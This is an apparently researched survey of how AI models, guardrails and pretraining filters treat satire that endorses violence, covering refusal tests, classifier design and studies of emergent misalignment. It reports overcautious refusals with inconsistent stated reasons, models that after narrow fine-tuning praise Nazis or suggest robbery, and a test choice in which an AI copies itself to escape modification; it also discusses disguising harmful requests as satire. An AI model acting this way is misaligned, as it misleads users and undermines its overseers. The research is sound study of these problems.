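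Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash were also the only models that never refused the flyer or the ordinary limerick, so both seem generally willing to write political material. But they differed in the kind of violent material they would write. Grok was about twice as likely to write the satire as the justification. It also refused 89 percent of violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 61 percent of those about permissive ones, and no other model showed a meaningful gap of that kind.

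Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to justify violence in earnest than to joke about it. Its arguments drew on the right to revolution, just war theory and the ethics of killing tyrants, which are standard topics in political philosophy, and it may have treated the request as an academic exercise. The scoring could also explain part of the difference, because the Board counted a limerick with no violent act in it as a refusal, even if the model had written a harmless joke about a king. The Board could not determine what caused the differences between models.

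The Board switched off the cloud providers' safety filters, so these figures mostly measure how the models themselves responded. A commercial product with its filters on might block more. The Board also instructed every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which presumably made refusals less common.

These results are only indirect evidence about satire on mass death. The targets were governments and their leaders, some of them living people, whereas the extinction memo threatens nobody in particular. A request for verse "endorsing" violence is also easy to read as sincere. Swift is unlikely to have described his pamphlet as an endorsement of cannibalism, and a satirist today would more likely ask for something that ridicules people who endorse violence. Five lines also leave little room for cues that the verse is satire. The newer models released since March may behave differently.

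The reason a model gives for refusing satire can be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, saying it could not criticise "any other specific political leader". It then produced all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Other tests of unnecessary refusal provide little evidence about satire. Several public benchmarks measure **over-refusal**, which means refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten collections, including several of these benchmarks, and found the older over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between current models. No over-refusal benchmark seems to be devoted to violent satire or fiction. The Board's limericks are a partial substitute, but the Board did not try to determine which refusals were unnecessary.

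### What models put into satire

Allowing the satire doesn't settle whether the result is harmless, because models may add insults that nobody requested. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, took serious headlines and satirical versions of them written by three older models. Another language model, Llama 3.3, then rated each headline for stereotypes and toxicity:

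| Model that wrote the satire | Stereotyped: serious → satirical | Toxic: serious → satirical |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 8.5% → 18.3% | 81.7% → 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.5% → 13.8% | 81.9% → 86.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 9.1% → 18.2% | 82.8% → 77.8% |

All three models wrote satire that was more stereotyped than the serious headlines it was based on. The satire was also more toxic for two of the models, but less toxic for Mistral.

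The evidence is stronger for stereotypes than for toxicity. The percentages imply samples of only 82, 94 and 99 headlines, so GPT-4's increase in stereotyped headlines is only five. Across all three samples, though, stereotyped headlines rose from 24 to 46 out of 275. Toxic headlines rose only from 226 to 231, which could easily be chance. The toxicity ratings are also hard to believe, since they imply that about 82 percent of the serious headlines were toxic. The rater may have marked headlines as toxic because the news was unpleasant. A guardrail model that did the same would wrongly block many satirical and factual articles about massacres.

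In a separate experiment, Dogra and colleagues had six models complete jokes whose original punchlines relied on stereotypes. A specialised classifier labelled 71 percent of the completed jokes toxic, and a language model labelled 35 percent. An operator could double the number of blocked jokes by switching from the language model to the classifier.

Telling the models to avoid being offensive helped only a little. In a small Mistral model, one of the two tested this way, the share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61 to 44 percent, but the share of toxic ones fell only from 27 to 26 percent. Current models may do better. Among the satirical headlines, 21 percent of those people rated as funny were stereotyped, compared with 13 percent of the rest, so a developer who rewards a model for being funny should check what else the reward encourages.

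### Written rules and a third label

A developer can write a policy in ordinary language and give it to a classifier along with the text it will assess. The policy might allow violent satire if it ridicules the people who want the violence. The developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

The Oversight Board used this method to count refusals. Its staff labelled 1,090 responses, wrote criteria for each kind of request and gave the criteria to Zentropi's CoPE model. They revised the instructions until the classifiers reached an F1 of 99 percent on those responses. On 390 new responses, the classifiers agreed with the human verdict 97 percent of the time. This shows the method can work well on an easy task. Most refusals begin by saying that the chatbot can't help, and the human reviewers agreed almost perfectly with one another. People agree much less about irony, so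 a written rule on satire would probably not perform as well.

The Qwen Team's Qwen3Guard adds a third label to safe and unsafe. It can call a text **controversial**, meaning that its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The operator could also send them for a second check, much as human review is worth its cost for cases in the middle range.

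To create the third label, the Qwen Team split its training data into two halves. On each half it trained two classifiers, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one became stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any text the two disagreed about became "controversial".

The third label therefore marks texts on which two classifiers differ, and people may disagree about other texts. If neither classifier had been trained on the hill town's code, both would classify "The lowlanders should all go swimming lol" as safe. Both might also classify Swift's proposal as unsafe. Neither text would then get the third label, so neither would be flagged for a second review.

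The table gives F1 scores in percent for the largest version of Qwen3Guard on English prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0, using the better-scoring mode for each benchmark. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. The third label lets the same classifier follow a stricter or looser policy, but it doesn't seem to make the classifier more accurate in general. The benchmarks evidently differ in how strict their labels are, so choosing the better mode for each one raises the average.

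The choice of mode matters mostly for requests. For the smallest version, it changed the F1 score by up to 14 points on English requests but by at most 2.4 points on replies. An operator could screen requests in loose mode, so that the comic writer gets a memo, and then check the memo itself.

None of this tests satire directly. Qwen3Guard's definition of violent content includes "depictions of violence", which, read literally, would cover the Board's limerick. None of its category definitions mentions satire.

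### Partial answers and questions

A chatbot can also give the user part of what they asked for. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to such partial answers in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They wrote neutral questions and paired each with a harmless motive and a malicious one. For a question asking for examples of comedic satire, the user was either a comedy writer studying the form for a show or someone who wanted satire that could be adapted to belittle particular groups "under the guise of humor".

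In the study, 480 participants in the United States played these roles and rated 3,840 answers. An answer could comply fully, refuse flatly, refuse with an explanation, offer something related, or comply partially by giving general information without specifics. On a seven-point scale, participants rated flat refusals 3.7 points less helpful than full answers, refusals with an explanation 3.1 points less helpful, and partial compliance 1.4 points less helpful. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance raised frustration less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

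In a further analysis, partial compliance lowered the helpfulness rating by about 0.8 points for people playing harmless users and 2.1 points for people playing malicious ones. If real users react the same way, partial answers disappoint malicious users more than harmless ones, as a developer would want. But Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether such answers prevent harm, and they combined the results from all topics, so reactions to the satire question alone could differ.

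The method doesn't transfer easily to creative writing. General information about satire may be enough for someone studying it, but a writer who asks for a satirical memo gets a bad one if it is vague. The partial answers in the study were also deliberately vague, and users were never told that anything had been left out, which seems a poor way to treat an honest user. For satire, it might be better for the chatbot to write the memo, leave out anything a sincere advocate could use, and tell the writer what is missing.

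When a request is unclear, the chatbot can ask a question before answering. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, lists working to understand the user's goals and clarifying "uncertain details" among its principles. Zheng and colleagues tested only single questions and answers and left longer conversations for later research, so their results don't show how well asking first works.

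The question a chatbot asks probably matters, because anyone can answer yes to "Is this satire?" If it asks whom the piece should ridicule, it can use the answer in the writing. If the target is the oil industry's habit of promising to cut emissions at some distant date, the memo can mock that habit in every paragraph, which makes it less useful as propaganda for extinction. A sincere advocate could lie about the target, but would then have to remove the jokes to use the memo as propaganda.

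### Whether to believe a stated purpose

One argument for considering a user's stated purpose is that a comic writer and a sincere advocate may ask for exactly the same text. A model that ignores their reasons has to help both or refuse both. If it refuses both, it blocks novelists, teachers and satirists, most of whom are telling the truth about their purpose. Models already respond to stated motives. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 or earlier, which often complied when the stated motive was harmless and shifted to various kinds of refusal when it was malicious.

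The objection is that anyone can claim a harmless purpose. OpenAI raises this in its rule against political persuasion aimed at a particular person. Someone might ask the model to persuade them to change their own vote while planning to use the answer on somebody else, and OpenAI warns that "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending". People also disguise harmful requests, and developers have to expect some to be presented as satire.

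A user's claim that a request is satire is evidence of satire only if satirists are more likely to make it than sincere advocates are. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a deadpan call for extermination, and that 980 are satirists and 20 are sincere. If 784 of the satirists and 8 of the sincere advocates say the request is satire, then about 1 percent of the people who say so are sincere, compared with nearly 6 percent of the people who don't. But once the sincere advocates learn that the claim works, all 20 will make it. About 2.5 percent of the people who make the claim will then be sincere, slightly more than the 2 percent among everyone who asks.

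A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by judging the text the model would produce. If a reasonable reader who found the memo without the request would recognise it as mockery, the writer's stated purpose doesn't need to be true, because a sincere advocate would gain little from the memo. Working instructions for killing people would be just as dangerous in a joke, so the model shouldn't provide them for any stated purpose.

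A user's stated purpose matters mainly for deadpan work that could pass as sincere. A model could refuse to write such a text or insist on adding cues that it is satire, but some satire depends on having none. A chatbot that required visible cues could have helped Swift with *A Modest Proposal*, but would probably have refused to help Lewin with *Report from Iron Mountain*.

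## Satire in training data: what filters remove and what models learn

A language model learns most of what it learns about satire during **pretraining**, when it is trained to predict the next word of web pages, books and other text. Developers first remove some of that text with a **pretraining filter**, which is a word list or a classifier. Losing one satirical article makes little difference to the model, but a filter that wrongly removes one will make the same mistake on every similar page, so the model could finish pretraining having seen very little deadpan satire. It would probably still recognise *A Modest Proposal* as satire, because so many school essays explain it, but it might interpret a new piece in the same style literally.

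### One memo and three kinds of filter

Suppose a comic magazine publishes this memo from an oil company:

> The board has approved human extinction as our route to net zero. Our AI assistant will book everyone's slot. Staff who go early may keep their parking space.

The simplest filter is a word list. A program removes any page that contains one of the listed words, or enough of them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, mention counting "dirty words" to catch adult websites that domain block lists miss. The memo contains no slurs or obscenities, so a list like that would not catch it. A list that included "extinction" would remove the memo, but it would also remove many pages about dinosaurs.

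A small classifier scores each page based on the labelled examples it learned from. The memo is polite, so a classifier trained on abusive comments would probably give it a low score. One trained on extremist manifestos might give it a high score, because some manifestos also discuss extinction.

A language-model judge can follow written instructions, which could include a rule about satire. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for harm and briefly justify each score. Such a judge might recognise from the parking space that the memo is a joke about corporate climate pledges. But if it were instructed to consider only whether a page presents mass death as desirable, it could give the memo a 5.

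Judges are too slow to read everything, so Maini and colleagues used the scores to train a small classifier. They ran it and a medium-sized language model over their data and kept the higher score for each page. This lets fewer harmful pages through, but the memo would be marked as harmful if either system mistakenly scored it too high.

Developers can also use a simple filter to select which pages a more compute-intensive one checks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method to try to remove biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. Their word list let about 92 percent of pages through, and a classifier could then check the rest using less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train the model. This works well for biology because it has a distinctive vocabulary, but a word list could miss satire that endorses a massacre in ordinary bureaucratic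 language.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that labels web pages "safe", "topical" or "toxic" for each of five kinds of harm. Most of its false positives were pages that reported on harm, a mistake similar to that of the moderation systems that mistake counterspeech for hate. None of the three labels is meant for satire. The memo might count as topical because it is about mass death, or as toxic because it appears to recommend mass death.

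Some current filters would leave the memo in the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detecting individual harms to future work. Other developers have published less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content but did not say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much satire these companies' models were trained on.

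A filter can also be meant to remove satire. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove text that violates "core socialist values", for example by "inciting the subversion of state power". A government that bans ridicule of its leaders would want such a filter to remove political satire.

### The June 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrail models on sentences from about 100,000 English web pages. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual terms (Shutterstock). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, were small classifiers for toxic or abusive text. The guardrails were Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

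Stranisci and colleagues give the joke "Not saying hostile missile attacks can't be a lot of fun" as an example of text with reasons both to keep and to remove it. The writer ends with a "LOL" and a swear word. A list of obscenities could match the swear word, and a violence classifier could flag the missiles, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether the writer likes missile attacks, since it could come from a video game review.

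Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. They agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46.

These figures suggest that the students were little or no more likely to remove flagged sentences than others. If both students removed about the same number of sentences, their agreement rate and kappa imply that each removed about 17 percent of the whole sample and that they agreed on removing about 9 percent. The removal rates for flagged sentences were 11.5 and 8.7 percent.

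The sampling explains some of this. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences for which the filters and guardrails gave different results, so for each of those sentences at least one system's result had to differ from the reader's judgment. They also built their collection around mentions of gender and regional origin. For both reasons, the keep rates don't carry over to satire. The researchers tabulate ten reasons for keeping or removing text, and none concerns humour. The students also judged single sentences, whereas a filter usually removes a whole page.

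MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. Both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of about 0.50 with the list of sexual terms, even though the list takes no account of context. Of the 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, each guardrail still labelled between 1.5 and 4.2 percent unsafe. Whether a satirical page survives could therefore depend a lot on which system the developer chose.

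Filters may be especially likely to remove satire about prejudice. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms matched 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68 percent and 44 percent, respectively. Some of the gap may come from pornography, which often names such groups. But a satirist who ridicules hatred of a group usually has to name the group too, so filters like these could remove the satire while letting through a politely worded call for violence.

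### A filter that removes almost everything about AI

Removing a lot of harmless text can be reasonable in an experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They used a list of 685 terms to find such text and trained one model without it.

Some terms were enough to remove a page by themselves, including "OpenAI", "transformer" and the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter also removed pages that contained, anywhere in the text, both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "AI" or "robot", and a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". It would remove the oil company's memo, which contains "AI" and "extinction", although the AI in the memo only books appointments. The second group of words included "goals", so the filter might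 also remove a football report with an advertisement for an AI product.

Tice and colleagues chose recall over precision. They tested the list on 529 documents they had labelled themselves, aiming to catch all 230 that described AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. It caught a news report about a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that was partly an advertisement for a networking course. The researchers say such a filter is probably unsuitable for a real product.

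They then trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. For two of them, about 1 percent of the data consisted of extra documents, written by other language models, in which an AI system behaves badly or well. Each model answered thousands of questions by choosing between two actions, one of which was **misaligned**, meaning it went against what the AI's developers and users would want. For example, an AI might copy itself to an outside server to avoid being changed. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

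| Pretraining data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents covered situations from the article questions but not the textbook questions, so the textbook column is a better test of whether their effects carried over to new situations. In that column, stories of good behaviour had a large effect and stories of bad behaviour had none. Filtering helped in both columns, but much less than adding stories of good behaviour, and doing both was only slightly better than adding those stories alone.

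The differences partly persisted after the models were trained to be chatbots. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

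These results give some reason to worry about satire in which machines exterminate humanity. But the filter treated comic and serious stories alike, so the effect of the comic ones is unknown. It also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to removing the negative stories. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, and they used a simple test, a choice between two written options.

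In many of the stories of good behaviour, the AI considers a harmful action and explicitly rejects it. Deadpan satire might mislead a model because it leaves that rejection to the reader. A model that learns by predicting the words on the page has to infer that the author disagrees with them, perhaps from other pages that discuss the piece.

### Removing knowledge and removing attitudes

The best evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They also trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, and the ones trained on filtered data knew much less of the targeted biology without getting worse at anything else the researchers measured. Someone who has a copy of a model can often undo its safety training by training it a little more. But the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of extra training on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models protected by other methods. They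 could still use information about that subject if someone put it in the prompt.

Maini and colleagues had less success with harmful text in general. They trained each model further on school mathematics, because even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards, and then measured **attack success**, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. A model pretrained only on the pages with the best safety score did worse (43.8 percent) than one pretrained on ordinary data (38.8 percent).

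They concluded that a model which has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, since people who have never come across satire tend to mistake it for sincere writing. But the increase was only five percentage points in a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model, and restricting the data to the safest pages may have removed other useful material. The experiment shows that heavy filtering can backfire, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation.

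O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two sets of results. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents prevents the model from learning it. Attitudes and habits, such as a willingness to be rude or to help with a harmful request, don't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of text. On this view, a model might need to read some harmful text to reject it reliably, but that text need not include instructions for making a weapon.

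If they are right, filtering out satire that endorses mass death would achieve little. *A Modest Proposal* includes prices and recipes, but nobody needs it to learn how to kill a child. A model might wrongly learn an attitude from it, but removing it would leave the same attitude in sincere texts that the filter missed. Filtering would matter more for satire that contains working instructions, which are as dangerous there as in a sincere text.

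### Sarcastic characters inside a model

In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model's representation of sarcasm can affect how it behaves. They were studying **emergent misalignment**, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving bad answers on unrelated topics. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

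In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into components called **features**. Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text, and researchers name it by reading the texts that activate it most. From 2.1 million features, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then tested which of them changed the model's behaviour.

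To test a feature, they strengthened it while the normal GPT-4o was writing and checked whether the answers became misaligned. They also weakened it in the badly trained models to see whether the answers improved. They limited the strength of each intervention so that at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

Ten features stood out, and each could push the answers in either direction. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The next three were all about sarcasm:

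- long passages of sarcastic bad advice
- sarcasm and satire in reported speech
- sarcastic remarks by fictional characters.

Three more of the ten were loosely related, including one for scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. These include sarcastic advisers, because their advice is bad if taken literally.

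This is good evidence that the sarcasm features helped cause the models' answers. It doesn't show that satirical web pages made the models worse, because the team never trained a model without such pages. A model trained without them might have relied more on the toxic persona, which has little to do with satire.

The grading also affects what the result means. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, with a separate category for those that were "obviously sarcastic, satirical, or absurd". The researchers treated these answers as a kind of incoherence and sampled replacements. But they told the grader not to use this category for harmful or evil answers, even if the model seemed to be joking. If a model was asked for its dearest wish and made a deadpan joke about abolishing humanity, the grader should have counted the answer as misaligned.

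That rule makes sense for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe, since a user could take the joke seriously. It also means dark jokes may account for some of the measured effect of the sarcasm features. Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned and confirmed that most were misaligned, but they used the same definition.

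They also compared models trained on absurdly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, with models trained on advice that was wrong in subtle, technical ways. The absurd advice activated the satire features more and led to more satirical answers, but the subtle advice led to slightly more misalignment. This is mildly reassuring about satire, since the training data that resembled it did no more damage than the data that looked respectable.

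### The same bad code with a good reason

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment after training GPT-4o on programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. As a control, the team kept the same answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

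Betley's team thought the stated purpose gave the model an innocent explanation for its answers. If so, what a model learns from a text depends on the text's context as well as its words, and a clear sign that a text is satire might make it safer to learn from.

Later tests found the protection incomplete. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. When the prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, they also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time.

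Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the training with GPT-4.1, a newer model. Its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions, but rose to 7.1 percent when the researchers surrounded the same questions with phrases about preparing class materials. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the phrases.

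In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless ones. They added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which gave the model an innocent reason for the answers. Without an instruction, nine of the ten resulting models hardly ever called themselves Hitler. But when the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of them did so up to 90 percent of the time, while others never did. The questions also used a particular answer format from the training data. This result is a problem for teaching a model that extreme statements belong only in comedy, because a request for comedy might then bring them out.

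Dilution doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Models trained on a mixture with only 5 percent insecure code passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them like computer code. If satire had a similar effect, ordinary test questions might not reveal it. A developer would also need to ask for a comic memo or a mock manifesto and check whether the model endorsed atrocities elsewhere in its answers.

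Neither the OpenAI study nor the teaching experiment trained a model on satire that endorses a catastrophe. Both trained the model to give bad answers as its own, in a short final stage of training. A satirical page in the pretraining data is somebody else's writing, seen once or a few times among billions of other pages, so its effect is probably much weaker.

### Five things a curator can do

A curator who finds a page that seems to endorse mass death could remove it, keep it unchanged, tag it or rewrite it with an explanation. The curator could also filter by **token** (a word or piece of a word), which means keeping the page but stopping the model from learning to produce the tokens that look harmful.

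| Choice | Evidence from related text | Cost | Likely error with satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Works for technical knowledge; training only on the safest pages raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8% | Low | Loses satire along with sincere advocacy |
| Keep | Ordinary data did better than the safest pages alone | None | Leaves sincere advocacy in as well |
| Tag | Attack success fell to about 8%, in combination with other methods | Scoring every page | Marks satire as harmful |
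| Rewrite | Attack success fell from 38.8% to 33.6% | High | Destroys the joke, or excuses a sincere text |
| Filter by token | Research on what models can do, not on their attitudes | Scoring every token | Removes the joke and leaves the set-up |

Nobody seems to have compared these choices on satire. The attack success rates all come from Maini and colleagues, who tested the methods on harmful web text in general.

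Filtering may also leave an unrepresentative sample of satire. Suppose that 10,000 pages seem to endorse mass death, but only 1,000 of them are sincere. A filter removes 900 of the sincere pages and 2,700 of the other 9,000, which reduces the share of sincere pages from 10 percent to 1.6 percent. The 2,700 harmless pages it removes are likely to be the most deadpan ones, because they are the easiest to mistake for advocacy. In most of the 6,300 harmless pages that remain, the author's attitude would be obvious, so a model trained on them may learn that satire is always easy to recognize.

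Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages as lessons, podcasts and similar formats. One page showed a postcard of a lynching, and the model turned it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. This preserves the history and adds a moral judgement, a clear improvement for that page. But the instructions also required every sentence to be safe "when read in isolation". A rewriter that followed them could produce a good essay about *A Modest Proposal* but could not keep Swift's sentences about cooking children, so a model trained on the essay would learn that satire exists without seeing how it works.

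A rewriter that guesses wrong could do more harm. If it mistook a neo-Nazi's sincere joke for an attack on neo-Nazis, it would turn the joke into a lesson that the joke's author never intended. Rewriting is also expensive. Maini and colleagues produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. At the price Tice and colleagues paid for their extra documents, about $500 per billion tokens, that much rewriting would cost roughly $50,000, compared with about $35,000 to train one of Tice's models from start to finish.

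After rewriting milder pages, Maini and colleagues turned the worst ones into examples of an assistant refusing a request, which lowered attack success to 25.1 percent. Adding moral lessons based on the same material lowered it to 20.0 percent. They then inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful pages, amounting to 5 percent of the length of the text. This can help because the model learns to associate the marker with harmful text, and because the developer can discard, as the model writes, the candidate continuations that make the marker most likely to come next.

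With tags as well, attack success was about 8 percent. It was about 30 percent when the marker was introduced only in the later chatbot training, so seeing it early seems to matter. Some of the gain may come from discarding risky continuations rather than from the tags. O'Brien and colleagues also retested some of Maini's models and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently better at resisting further harmful training. A prompt with a series of harmful examples could still bypass their safeguards.

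A single tag for harm would probably work badly for satire. If a classifier gave Swift's satire the same tag as a manifesto, the model would learn to treat them alike, and a developer who steered it away from the tag would steer it away from both. A more informative tag could name the source, such as a satirical magazine. This takes almost no work when the publisher is known, and the model could learn what the publisher's articles have in common. It wouldn't help with anonymous posts. If the curator trusted authors' own claims to be joking, the Daily Stormer's contributors could get their work tagged as satire.

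Filtering individual tokens instead of removing whole pages should suit a page that is harmless except for one dangerous fact. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which Stranisci and colleagues cite. In the memo, the obvious tokens to filter are "human extinction". Without them, the board has approved something unspecified as its route to net zero, and the model would learn how a dull memo sounds but miss what makes this one satire. In a sincere manifesto, the author may endorse extinction in every paragraph, so filtering a few words would leave most of the endorsement in place.

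On this evidence, a curator should probably keep most satire, name its source where possible, and remove working instructions regardless of tone. Sincere manifestos are a harder decision, because a model trained without any might fail to identify new ones. A few manifestos with historical commentary could teach it more than thousands of copies without it.

Researchers could test this advice fairly cheaply by training small models on different versions of a few thousand satirical calls for mass death. One model would get the texts without labels, one with the publisher's name and one with an explanation, while a fourth would be trained without them. The researchers would then compare how well the models recognise new satire and check whether any of them starts to endorse killing, both in ordinary conversation and when a user asks it to be funny. Repeating the experiment with sincere calls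 for mass death would show whether the author's attitude affects what a model learns.
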